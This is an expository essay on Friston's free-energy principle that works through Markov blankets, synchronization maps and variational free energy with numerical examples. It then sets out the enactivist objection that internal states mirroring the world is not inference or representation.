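# Whether internal states that track the world from behind a Markov blanket are inferring it

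## Markov blankets, steady states and Bayesian inference

The free-energy principle is a mathematical framework for describing systems that stay distinct from their surroundings, such as cells, brains and whole organisms. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed it since about 2006, first as a theory of the brain and later as a theory of anything that persists. Its best-known claim is that if a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates the states inside a system from those outside, the internal states come to mirror the external ones. Proponents interpret this mirroring as inference. Some critics dispute the mathematics, while others accept it but deny that mirroring amounts to inference, or that inference of this sort amounts to belief.

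### Inside, outside and boundary

The usual example is a living cell, where the relevant variables fall into three groups. External states (η) describe the surroundings, such as how much sugar the fluid around the cell contains. Internal states (μ) describe the chemistry inside the cell. Blanket states (b) describe the boundary, which is the membrane and the structures attached to it. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) divides the blanket states into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. The sensory states are those of the cell's surface, and the active states are those of the actin filaments under the membrane, which help the cell move and change shape.

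What makes the membrane a Markov blanket is a fact about probabilities. Suppose that sugar outside the cell and sugar-digesting enzymes inside it rise and fall together, so that a biologist who measures the enzymes can make a fair guess at the sugar. Now suppose she already knows the exact state of the membrane, every receptor and pore included. If the membrane is a Markov blanket, measuring the enzymes will no longer improve her guess at all. Internal and external states are then conditionally independent given the blanket:

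p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of random variables. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, leave the rest of the network with no further information about it. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues warn in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that much of the free-energy literature now treats the blanket as a physical boundary of the organism, whereas Pearl used it as a feature of a scientist's model.

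If all the variables together follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the condition becomes very simple. The covariance matrix records how each pair of variables varies together. Its inverse, the precision matrix Π, records which pairs remain related once all the other variables are fixed, and a Markov blanket is a zero in Π wherever an internal variable meets an external one. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a case with one variable of each kind:

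| Π | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| μ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Inverting this matrix gives η and μ a variance of 0.75 each and a covariance of 0.25, so their correlation is one third. When b is fixed, both variables have a mean of −b/2 and vary independently around it. In this example, then, the inside and outside are correlated only through the boundary.

### Noisy motion at steady state

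To model how the three groups of variables change over time, physicists give each variable a drift, a systematic push that depends on the current state, and add random jolts. No one can predict a single run of such a system, but the probability distribution over many runs changes in a lawful way. In some systems this distribution eventually stops changing, though the states themselves keep moving. The system is then at steady state. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, work through the simplest case, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which the drift is linear in the state and the noise has constant strength. If the drift pulls the system back towards the centre, the distribution settles into a Gaussian.

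Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, suggest thinking of an organism's steady-state distribution as its phenotype, the recognisable pattern of states that persists for a while. They also point out that the principle takes the steady state as an axiom. It does little to establish whether a given system has one or to explain how the system reached it. This is a substantial assumption because cells grow, divide and die, so the distribution can at best stay constant for part of a cell's life. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, require only that a thing's distribution stay constant over the timescale on which the thing is said to exist.

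The next ingredient is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability. A state with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a state with probability one in a hundred has a surprisal of 4.6. At steady state the drift can be written entirely in terms of this quantity, or equivalently of log p:

drift = Γ∇log p(x) + Q∇log p(x)

Here ∇log p(x) points in the direction in which probability rises most steeply. If Γ or Q varies from place to place, the equation gains a correction term. The matrix Γ is half the covariance of the noise, and its part of the motion climbs towards probable states just fast enough to offset the scattering from the noise. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign, so its part of the motion, the solenoidal flow, always runs at right angles to ∇log p(x).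 This flow circulates along lines of equal probability and leaves the distribution unchanged. Friston compares the two parts together to "walking up a winding mountain path".

A system without solenoidal flow is at equilibrium, and a film of it would look statistically the same played backwards. Living things are not at equilibrium. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues review recordings of large-scale brain activity, which do differ statistically when played backwards, and several of the studies they cover found that this asymmetry was greater during mental tasks than at rest.

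Solenoidal flow also means that a statistical boundary need not be a causal one. In the three-variable example with noise of unit strength and no circulation, the drift of the external variable is −(η + 0.5b), which does not depend on the internal variable μ. Da Costa and colleagues then add a solenoidal term that links inside and outside, and the drift becomes −(η + 1.5b + 2μ). The internal variable now affects the external one directly, but the precision matrix keeps its zero, so b is still a Markov blanket. A blanket in the steady-state distribution therefore does not guarantee that inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. Friston and colleagues stipulate that external states influence neither internal nor active states, and that internal states influence neither external nor sensory ones. According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*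 (2021), a sensory-and-active partition, a Markov blanket and a solenoidal flow that keeps inside and outside apart are in principle three independent conditions, and the argument for the free energy principle needs all three.

### Bayes' rule and free energy

Bayes' rule states how a probability should change in the light of evidence. Take a bacterium that drifts between sugar-rich and sugar-poor water, and suppose that a quarter of the places it visits are rich. In rich water a certain receptor is occupied 90% of the time, in poor water 10% of the time. The receptor is now occupied. How likely is it that the water is rich? Rich water with an occupied receptor has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and poor water with an occupied receptor 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Together they make 0.30, and 0.225 out of 0.30 is 75%. In symbols:

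p(η | b) = p(b | η) p(η) / p(b)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over external states given the blanket state. The denominator sums over every possible external state, which is easy with two kinds of water but, as Bruineberg and colleagues explain, rarely feasible in realistic problems. Statisticians therefore often use variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

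The free-energy principle borrows the method and lets the internal states do the picking. It pairs each internal state μ with an encoded belief q, a probability distribution over external states. In the Gaussian case the rule that does the pairing, the synchronization map, turns μ into the mean of the distribution. The distance to the posterior is the KL divergence, the average under q of log(q/posterior). It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Variational free energy adds the surprisal:

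F(b, μ) = KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ)

Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprisal, and the two are equal when the encoded belief is exactly right. For the bacterium with its occupied receptor, leaving the probability of the internal state itself out of the sum, the figures in nats are:

| Encoded probability of rich water | KL divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
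|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Ignoring the receptor and staying at 25% is the worst of these. Overconfidence at 95% costs about as much as shrugging at 50%.

The formula contains the posterior, which was too hard to compute, but a little algebra turns it into an expected energy minus an entropy, F = E[−log p(η, b, μ)] − H[q], where E is the average under q and H[q] measures how spread out q is. This version needs only the joint probabilities. For the 50% row, these are 0.225 and 0.075, and they give 1.35 without first computing the posterior, 75%. A process can thus reduce free energy step by step without access to the posterior, which is why free energy is useful in statistics and machine learning.

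The full formula, which the table simplifies, has μ in both terms, so a change in the internal state alters both the encoded belief and the probability of the internal state itself.

### What the principle claims

Millidge and colleagues set out the argument in steps. They assume a noisy system at steady state and rewrite its drift as a climb towards probable states plus circulation. They add a Markov blanket, so that the average motion of the internal states depends only on probabilities of internal and blanket states, and then pair internal states with distributions over external ones. Under suitable conditions the internal states then move, on average, down a gradient of free energy, as a variational algorithm in statistics does. Friston concluded that the internal states of any system with a blanket and a stable long-run distribution "will appear to engage in some form of Bayesian inference".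 Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found counterexamples to the lemma behind that first version, and later versions derive the conclusion differently. Most recently, Pearson (2026) stated in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* that the inferential reading requires a steady state and a smooth map between expected internal and expected external states, as well as a blanket. Friston and colleagues liken the free energy principle to the principle of least action in mechanics. As mathematics it cannot be refuted, and it yields testable theories only once someone commits to a specific model of a specific system.

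Four claims tend to run together in this literature, each stronger than the one before:

1. The internal states covary with the external states.
2. The internal states behave as if they were inferring the external states.
3. The internal states carry out inference about the external states.
4. The internal states are beliefs, with content that can be true or false.

The dispute is over which of the steps from one to the next the mathematics has earned.

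Covariation is a weak requirement. Tree rings covary with rainfall, and a correlation of one third was enough to meet the requirement in the three-variable example. But a Markov blanket alone does not guarantee covariation, because a system completely sealed off from its surroundings also satisfies the independence condition.

A system performs as-if inference when the equations of inference correctly describe its behaviour, whether or not it is inferring anything. A thrown ball moves as if it had compared all possible paths and chosen the one of stationary action, but no physicist supposes that it did. Proponents usually word their results this way. Da Costa and colleagues write that internal states "appear to infer" external ones, and in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) describe systems that "look as if" they estimate posterior probabilities.

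To carry out inference, a system has to do something that the equations only describe. At a minimum, its internal state should change in response to evidence at the blanket, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. What else inference requires is contested. Millidge and colleagues report the principle as the claim that a system can be "construed as" minimising free energy and is "thus performing variational Bayesian inference", which is a large step from how the system can be described to what it does. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a scientist performing inference with a model of the cell from the cell itself inferring, and success at the first is no evidence for the second.

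Belief with content requires still more. Someone who believes that there is sugar in the water is wrong if there is none. Ramstead and colleagues distinguish this everyday sense of "belief", which comes with truth conditions, from the sense in Bayesian statistics, where a belief is just a probability distribution, and say they always mean the latter. Others are less guarded. Da Costa and colleagues, in the same paper where they write that internal states "appear to infer", also announce "a physics of things that hold beliefs about other things". In the statistical sense, these things hold beliefs almost by definition, since the encoded belief is a distribution that the theory assigns to each internal state. To hold beliefs in the everyday sense, the bacterium would have to be capable of being mistaken about sugar.

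## The case that internal states infer external ones

Da Costa and colleagues (2021) make the fullest case for inference behind a Markov blanket. They consider systems whose variables together follow a Gaussian distribution, which keeps the algebra short enough to check by hand. Two earlier works made the same argument in more general terms. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, tried to derive quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from the same starting point as inference. Parr, Da Costa and Friston (2019), in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, condensed the part on inference and connected it with heat. All three works start from the observation that each state of the blanket has typical internal and external states associated with it.

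### Pairing the inside with the outside

Suppose we filmed a system for a very long time and kept only the frames in which the blanket is in state b. The internal states in these frames would vary, but they would have an average, the expected internal state μ(b). The external states would also have an average, the expected external state η(b). Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with vision. Their blanket state is an impression on the retina together with the direction of gaze. For each such state, there is an expected scene in front of the eyes and an expected pattern of activity in the visual cortex.

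The synchronization map σ takes one average to the other. To find its value for a given expected internal state, pick a blanket state that yields this internal state, then look up the expected external state for the same blanket state. The recipe works as long as any two blanket states that share an expected internal state also share an expected external state. In a Gaussian system with all averages set to zero, the formulas are:

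η(b) = Σ_ηb Σ_b⁻¹ b

μ(b) = Σ_μb Σ_b⁻¹ b

σ(μ) = Σ_ηb Σ_μb⁻ μ

Here Σ_b is the covariance of the blanket states, and Σ_ηb and Σ_μb are the covariances of the external and internal states, respectively, with the blanket states. The raised minus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none.

The three-variable example shows the map at its simplest. Its covariances, from the inverse of the precision matrix given earlier, are:

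| Σ | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| b | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| μ | 1/4 | −1/2 | 3/4 |

The blanket variable has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −1/2 with each of its neighbours, so η(b) and μ(b) both equal −b/2. Dividing one covariance by the other gives σ(μ) = μ. The two sides match here because the example is symmetric, but the map does not require internal and external states to resemble each other. Recording the internal variable in units a tenth of the size would make its values ten times as large, and σ would then multiply them by 0.1.

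Da Costa and colleagues also checked the map σ numerically. They drew a million samples from a Gaussian distribution with a Markov blanket, sorted them into bins by blanket state, averaged the internal and external states in each bin, and applied σ to the internal averages. The results matched the external averages. In a second system, which did not meet the condition on blanket states, σ gave zero for every bin. The map also worked when they took samples from simulated trajectories of a noisy system instead of drawing them independently.

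Friston, and Parr and colleagues, had paired the most likely states instead of the averages, but the two are the same in a Gaussian distribution. As an illustration, Parr and colleagues generated a series of blanket states, each a single number, and two internal and two external numbers for each blanket state. The internal points scattered around one curve and the external points around another. Because the blanket has one dimension, the most likely states on each side can vary along only one dimension, however many variables there are, and σ matches the points of one curve with those of the other. Friston calls the matched pairs a "conditional synchronisation manifold" and compares them to generalised synchrony, in which the states of one dynamical system become a function of the states of another.

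### Assigning a belief

A single best value for the external state is not yet a Bayesian belief, which also needs a measure of uncertainty. Da Costa and colleagues therefore assign to each internal state μ a Gaussian distribution over external states:

q(η) = N(η; σ(μ), Π_η⁻¹)

The belief has mean σ(μ). Its covariance is the inverse of Π_η, the block of the precision matrix for the external variables. The true posterior has the same covariance. In a Gaussian system, this covariance doesn't depend on the blanket state, so every belief can use it. In the example, Π_η is 2, so the variance is 1/2.

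Suppose that the blanket is in state b = 1, and that a statistician who knows the system's long-run statistics can see only the blanket. Before she looks, her estimate of the external state has mean 0 and variance 3/4. She also knows that when the external state is η, the blanket state has mean −2η/3 and variance 2/3. Once she sees b = 1, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian over the external state with mean −1/2 and variance 1/2. The expected internal state for b = 1 is −1/2, and the belief assigned to it has mean σ(−1/2) = −1/2 and variance 1/2, which is the same distribution the statistician reached.

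The match holds for every blanket state, so the argument shows more than a correlation. Internal and external states have a correlation of only one third in this example, yet the expected internal state recovers the posterior exactly. It also gives the most probable external state, because a Gaussian peaks at its mean. Statisticians call finding this peak maximum a posteriori estimation, and Da Costa and colleagues describe expected internal states as performing it. They read the steady-state distribution as a generative model, a description of how hidden causes produce data, with external states as the causes and blanket and internal states as the consequences.

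Two things limit what the match can support. First, it concerns the average internal state, while the actual internal state in any one frame varies around −1/2 with a variance of 1/2. Second, the internal state determines only the mean of the belief. The theorist supplies the width from the precision matrix, and Friston says explicitly that the internal states do not represent the quantity that determines it. This makes no difference in the Gaussian case, because the width never changes.

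Few real systems are Gaussian, so for most the proponents use the Laplace approximation, which replaces a smooth distribution with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The synchronization map then approximates the expected external state, and the assigned belief approximates the posterior. Friston and Parr and colleagues used this approximation from the start, which is why their conclusion is about approximate Bayesian inference.

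### Prediction error and free energy

With the blanket still at b = 1, an internal state other than −1/2 corresponds to a belief that is off target. The KL divergence takes a simple form when both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance:

KL = ½ (σ(μ) − η(b)) Π_η (σ(μ) − η(b))

In the example this is (μ + ½)², which is zero at μ = −½ and grows on either side. Apart from the factor of one half, the expression is a squared prediction error weighted by precision, so the expected internal state is the one at which the weighted error is smallest. Neuroscientists know such expressions from predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

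The error here is the difference between the belief's mean and the expected external state, which nothing inside a system can access directly. Parr and colleagues bring the account closer to predictive coding by splitting the problem into two errors: the difference between the actual blanket state and the one the belief predicts, and the difference between the belief and the prior. At η = −1/2, the predicted blanket state is 1/3 and the actual one is 1, so the first error pulls η down, while the second pulls it up towards the prior mean of 0. After weighting, both pulls have a strength of 2/3 and cancel, which makes −1/2 the posterior mean.

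Variational free energy adds to the KL divergence the surprisal of the blanket and internal states. For b = 1, in nats:

| Internal state μ | Mean of assigned belief | KL divergence | Surprisal of b and μ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 3.99 |
| −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 3.99 |

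Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in every Gaussian system with a synchronization map, the expected internal state for each blanket state has the lowest free energy. On this basis, they say that expected internal states solve the same problem as a variational algorithm.

Once σ exists, the minimum at −0.5 in both columns follows from the definitions. The KL divergence is lowest there because σ was constructed to map the expected internal state to the expected external state. The surprisal is lowest there because the mean of a Gaussian is its most probable value, whatever belief anyone attaches to it. The substantive question about a given system is therefore whether it has such a map.

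Friston himself offers a "deflationary account" on which the whole construction consists of observing that "there must be a pair of internal and external modes for every blanket state" (modes are the most likely states) and then applying Bayes' rule. In the first version he presents, the belief is the posterior by definition, so free energy at the most likely internal state equals surprisal. He allows that one could read this as a mathematical "sleight of hand". Later work develops his second version, which uses the Gaussian approximation.

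A result that follows from definitions can still be useful. The rewriting shows that a statistical quantity has its minimum at the average state of the system's interior, which the physics determines independently. Proponents want this link between statistics and physics, and its value depends on what people can take from one field and use in the other.

### Relaxation after a surprise

Everything so far describes averages at steady state. To study how systems return to steady state, Da Costa and colleagues simulated small Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes that start from an improbable blanket state. They compare the procedure to a common protocol in neurophysiology, in which an experimenter presents the same stimulus many times and averages the responses.

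The first system had two external, two blanket and two internal variables, and the analysis followed the expected internal state given the blanket state. Free energy sometimes rose in single runs, but its average over many runs fell steadily. From about the hundredth time step, when the system had returned to steady state, the predictions of the external states were accurate and the prediction errors were normally distributed around zero.

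In a system with one variable of each kind, the internal state began close to the value at which inference is exact. Solenoidal flow then carried it to values where the assigned belief was wrong, but it later returned and the belief became accurate again. Although solenoidal flow caused this temporary error, it also makes such systems return to steady state faster than they otherwise would.

In a further simulation, with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables, even the average free energy rose for a time. This can happen because solenoidal flow keeps the probability of the whole state constant, including the external part, whereas free energy depends only on the blanket and internal states. The three-variable example shows this most clearly when the noise and the pull towards probable states are removed, leaving only a circulation between inside and outside. The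 blanket then stays at b = 1 while η and μ move in a circle. If they start at η = 1/2 and μ = −1/2, the free energy is 1.99. A quarter of a turn later, η is −1/2, μ is 1/2 and the free energy is 3.99. After another quarter it is back at 1.99, and it keeps rising and falling in this way while the probability of the whole state stays the same.

Living systems are different, Da Costa and colleagues point out, because they dissipate energy. In a dissipative system, they say, the average can rise only momentarily, when circulation outweighs the pull towards probable states. They describe the general pattern as a "nearly monotonic decrease".

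The earlier works had claimed more. Friston and Parr and colleagues took the motion of the most likely external state, translated it through σ by the chain rule of calculus, and concluded that the most likely internal state moves down the gradient of free energy:

dμ(b)/dt = −Γ_σσ ∇F(μ(b), b)

The matrix Γ_σσ, computed from the external noise and the slope of σ, sets the speed of descent. If the equation holds, free energy never increases as the most likely internal state changes. The 2021 paper does not repeat the equation. It locates the minimum of free energy exactly and uses simulation to study the path towards it.

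The simulations are not much of a test of inference, and Da Costa and colleagues do not present them as one. They explain that free energy falls overall because states that are probable at steady state have low free energy. A system that starts in an improbable state and returns to its usual ones will therefore show the fall. Testing real organisms would require simultaneous recordings of the inside, the surroundings and the interface between them, first to check for a Markov blanket and then to look for a synchronization map. Da Costa and colleagues call accounting for such data an outstanding challenge.

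### Action as control

A bacterium does not just register sugar, it swims. To include this, the proponents treat the blanket's sensory states s and active states a separately, and ask which active and internal states go with a given sensory state. The answer has the same form as before: the expected active and internal states jointly minimise free energy. In the free-energy literature the name for this is active inference. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the Gaussian case it amounts to minimising

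[s, a, μ] K [s, a, μ]ᵀ

where K is the precision matrix of the sensory, active and internal states taken together. An engineer would recognise the expression as a cost for straying from a target. The target is zero, the mean of the steady-state distribution, and K says how heavily each deviation counts.

Suppose a sensory variable and an active variable each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1/2. The expected action is then −1 when the sensory variable is 2, and 1 when it is −2. On average, action opposes the disturbance, as a thermostat does, and physiologists call this homeostasis. When one of the simulated systems started from a surprising sensory state, the active variable rose at first, and its later rises accompanied plunges in the sensory variable. It followed the sensory variable with a short delay, which Da Costa and colleagues say one can interpret as a reaction time.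 They attribute the whole correspondence to solenoidal flow.

The comparison extends to PID control, which responds to the current error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. It is the standard method for applications such as cruise control and heating, and according to Da Costa and colleagues, more than 90% of engineered controllers use it or a version without the rate-of-change term. They derive PID control by replacing the sensory variable with a chain of its integral, its value and its derivative. If the sensory process can be written as a linear function of such a chain, the expected active and internal states steer all three towards zero, and the steady-state distribution and the chain determine the strength of each correction. They add that simple molecular systems have been found to implement PID control, and that biologists increasingly use it to explain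 how bacteria navigate chemical gradients.

Parr and colleagues call systems that behave this way "self-evidencing". By keeping their blanket states unsurprising, such systems raise the evidence, in the statistical sense, for the model that their steady state provides. Parr and colleagues add that, to a physiologist, this is a statement of homeostasis.

### What the proponents conclude

Da Costa and colleagues conclude in their 2021 paper that internal states "look as if they perform variational Bayesian inference". Their reason, which they call "simple", is that a system with a Markov blanket and a steady state will look as if it were responding to disturbances in order to return to that state. The derivation supports this claim of as-if inference for expected states in Gaussian systems with a synchronization map. But in the sentence after the quoted conclusion, they write that internal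 and active states "perform active inference", without "as if", and the mathematics of action does not justify that stronger claim.

Proponents value the result because it connects fields that developed separately. Neuroscientists had long described perception as Bayesian inference, and engineers had long built controllers, without deriving either from physics. In this account, both follow from a noisy system at steady state with a boundary. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls wanting an "unbroken narrative" from mathematical physics through neuroscience to artificial intelligence. The result also has a practical use, since someone who writes down a generative model can simulate a creature's behaviour by letting its internal and active states minimise free energy. The thesis mentions simulations of handwriting and eye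 movements.

Parr and colleagues also link inference to heat. The heat that a system gives off along a path measures how much more surprising it would be to see the system take that path in reverse. The same equations of motion describe the system's changing beliefs, so on this account inference gives off heat. They also stress that the mathematics applies at any scale. The internal states of a population appear to infer the states of other populations, but if an analyst draws the blanket around one individual instead, that individual's internal states appear to infer the rest of its population too.

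Critics can object that an argument this general makes everything cognitive. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that systems people ordinarily regard as cognitive may differ from simpler ones in how much structure their generative models have. A brain might need a model with many nested levels, or one that covers trajectories of external states and not just their current values. They do not say where the line between the two kinds of system would fall.

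Later statements of the argument follow the same steps but describe what internal states do in different words. Da Costa writes that a thing with a steady state can be interpreted as adaptive, but also that its internal states encode probabilistic beliefs and continuously update them. He now thinks the boundary is properly defined using whole paths instead of momentary states. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues, who review the principle as outsiders, go through the same steps and say that, according to the principle, cognition is "attempting to encode the most probable external state in the internal state". The word "attempting" implies that cognition could fail at this, but no step of the derivation refers to an attempt.

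Papers from 2026 vary just as widely in how literally they describe the inference. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* reports the principle as claiming that internal states "can be interpreted as performing approximate Bayesian inference". *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering paper, sets out the same sequence of noisy dynamics and Markov blanket for artificial agents, and says without qualification that "the agent infers a posterior". *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, is more cautious and includes an "as if" in its premises. If a system has a blanket and can be described as if it had a generative model that it keeps updating, then its equations can be rewritten as a descent on free energy. In this version, the argument's conclusion is also an as-if description.

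Friston had asked in 2019 whether the lemma turns every system with a Markov blanket into a little statistician. A human statistician chooses a model, which may be wrong, and then works out what the data imply. The "natural statistician" behind a blanket makes no such choice, because the steady state is its model. It is therefore "guaranteed to use the correct generative model", but it does not know that model or how it arrived at its estimates, and it never compares hypotheses. Friston nevertheless says that internal states represent external ones. He means that each internal state corresponds to a probability distribution and that this distribution is about external states. He adds in a footnote that a belief in this sense "is not a propositional belief".

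## The enactivist case that mirroring is not representation

Enactivists ask why anyone should call Friston's natural statistician a statistician at all.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). On this view, cognition is something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than the building of an inner picture of them. The view grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, in which Humberto Maturana and Varela defined living things as networks of processes that keep producing themselves and keep themselves distinct from everything else. Enactivism is allied with ecological psychology, which James Gibson founded. Ecological psychologists hold that animals pick up the information they need directly from a richly structured environment, and that they perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer them,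 as an apple offers eating.

Both schools oppose Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perception is unconscious inference, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy has tied closely to the free-energy principle. In Andy Clark's account of the reasoning behind this idea, the brain has direct access only to changes in its own states, so it must infer what in the world is causing them. A Markov blanket seems to make the argument exact, because it puts a boundary between a system's internal states and the world the system is supposed to know about.

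### Two clocks on a beam

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, accept that there is a boundary but deny that anything has to infer what is on the other side. Their main example comes from Christiaan Huygens, who noticed in the seventeenth century that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each pendulum moves the beam a little as it swings, and the beam nudges the other pendulum. The clocks do not synchronize if someone holds the beam still, if their periods differ too much, or if the beam is too rigid or too flexible.

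In the language of the free-energy principle, one clock is the inside, the other is the outside and the beam is the blanket. Once the clocks are in step, the state of the first predicts the state of the second, although the two interact only through the beam. Average surprisal is at its lowest and the divergence from the posterior is zero. On this description, the first clock has therefore "inferred" the hidden state of the second and counts as a model of it.

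Bruineberg and colleagues agree that one can describe the clocks this way, but they think the description adds nothing, because the mechanics of two pendulums and a beam already explain the match. They also think it wrongly credits the match to the first clock. Each clock stands in the same relation to the other, so nothing singles out the first as the one doing the inferring, and whether they synchronize depends on the whole arrangement.

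In *Life as we know it*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of small subsystems with short-range forces and simple electrochemical dynamics, and argued that the internal states of the cluster that formed would come to infer the external ones. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, "inference" here refers to whatever process gives the internal and external states high mutual information, which means that each predicts the other well. Philosophers normally use the word for a relation between states that represent something, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the soup contains any such states.

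The clocks are not an ideal example of a Markov blanket. Huygens' clocks swung in opposite directions, and when two equal pendulums do this exactly, their pushes cancel and the beam stays at rest. The state of the beam would then give an observer no information about either pendulum's position, but the position of one would still reveal the position of the other. Inside and outside would therefore not be independent given the blanket. Holding the beam fixed shows that the clocks interact only through it, but this is a causal fact, and a Markov blanket is defined statistically. A defender of the principle could reply that it does not apply to the clocks.

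This reply does not help much, because the three-variable Gaussian system of the earlier sections meets every condition and is still symmetric. Exchanging η and μ leaves its precision matrix unchanged. The synchronization map turns the expected internal state into an exact posterior over external states, and the reverse map turns the expected external state into an exact posterior over internal states. Splitting the blanket into sensory and active states makes no difference, because the inside's active states are the outside's sensory states. If the mathematics shows that a bacterium infers the sugar around it, then in a system like this one it also shows that the sugar infers the bacterium. Proponents can accept that as a statement about as-if inference, but it is much harder to accept as a statement about what sugar does.

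### Covariation and content

The match between the clocks is a case of covariation. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that covariation is not enough for representation. A state has content if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be right or wrong. The number of rings in a trunk covaries with the tree's age, but fifty rings do not present the tree as being fifty years old, so they cannot be right or wrong about its age.

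Hutto and Myin think the word "information" obscures the difference between mirroring and representation because it has two senses. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the statistical sense, but information in the everyday sense is something a person can be told, and it may be false. Anyone who wants to explain content in terms of information has to get from the statistical sense to the everyday one without assuming content, which Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content.

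The problem also worries people on the other side. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, hope to fit content into the principle, but they grant that existing theories of neural representation have presupposed the relation they set out to explain. They also cite the philosopher William Ramsey, who observes that neuroscientists often say a cell represents a stimulus because it responds selectively to it. Skin also responds selectively to sunlight, he notes, but hardly anyone would say that a tan represents the sun.

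The formula for mutual information shows how far it is from content:

I(η; μ) = KL[p(η, μ) ‖ p(η) p(μ)]

Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one that would hold if they were independent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), so the correlation of one third in the three-variable example gives about 0.06 nats. The value is the same whichever variable comes first, whereas a belief can be about sugar without sugar being about the belief. Reversing the sign of the internal variable also leaves the value unchanged. A chemical that rises with sugar and one that falls with it can therefore have equal mutual information with sugar, so mutual information cannot distinguish a belief that sugar is plentiful from a belief that it is scarce.

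The KL divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior gives defenders of representation a stronger argument. It grows as the belief departs from the posterior, so it seems to measure misrepresentation, and only something with content can misrepresent. In *Enactivism and predictive processing* (2018), Michael Kirchhoff and Ian Robertson reply that the KL divergence is a relative entropy, and that relative entropy reduces, in several further steps, to covariance. Since facts about covariance do not entail facts about content, they conclude that the divergence measures only information.

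The reduction is easy to see for some divergences. The divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over blanket states, is the mutual information between external and blanket states, about 0.20 nats in the three-variable example. The reduction is less obvious for the divergence that is supposed to measure error, because it involves a distribution that the theory pairs with an internal state. The problem for the defender is that the value of this divergence depends on the map used for the pairing. With the blanket at b = 1 and the internal state at −½, the synchronization map gives a divergence of 0. A rival map that reversed the sign would pair the same physical state with a belief centred on +½, and the divergence would be 1. The divergence measures an error only if the internal state already has the content that the map assigns to it, so the divergence cannot be the source of that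 content.

All this shows that covariation is not sufficient for content. It might be sufficient when combined with something else, such as the function that natural selection gave a state or how an organism uses that state, as several theories of content propose. Hutto and Myin doubt that any of these theories succeeds for simple minds, but the example of the tree rings does not support this further claim by itself.

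### A crooked scientist

To explain what internal states are for if they do not describe the world, Bruineberg and colleagues begin with the two terms of free energy, divergence and surprisal. They use the version in which surprisal concerns only sensory states, whereas the earlier formula also included internal states. In this version, an organism can reduce the divergence by changing only its internal states, but it has to act to reduce the surprisal. For example, a person with a temperature of 39.8 °C could in principle adjust her internal dynamics until they predicted that temperature, but she would not live long, so it would be better for her to act by going to the doctor.

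Hohwy himself acknowledges that someone sinking towards the bottom of the sea with a weight around their feet may perceive the situation perfectly and be no better off for it. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the person needs the knife in their pocket to stand out as a way of cutting the rope. In their view, a perfectly accurate hypothesis is worthless if it does not specify what to do.

Bruineberg and colleagues therefore object to comparing brains with scientists. A good scientist weighs rival hypotheses fairly, whereas a brain is committed in advance to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the experiment until it gets the desired result. Someone tripping on the stairs has excellent evidence that they are falling, yet their brain must treat falling as improbable and try to get them back on their feet. They conclude that if the brain is a scientist, it is "a crooked and fraudulent scientist",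 and that no other kind could survive.

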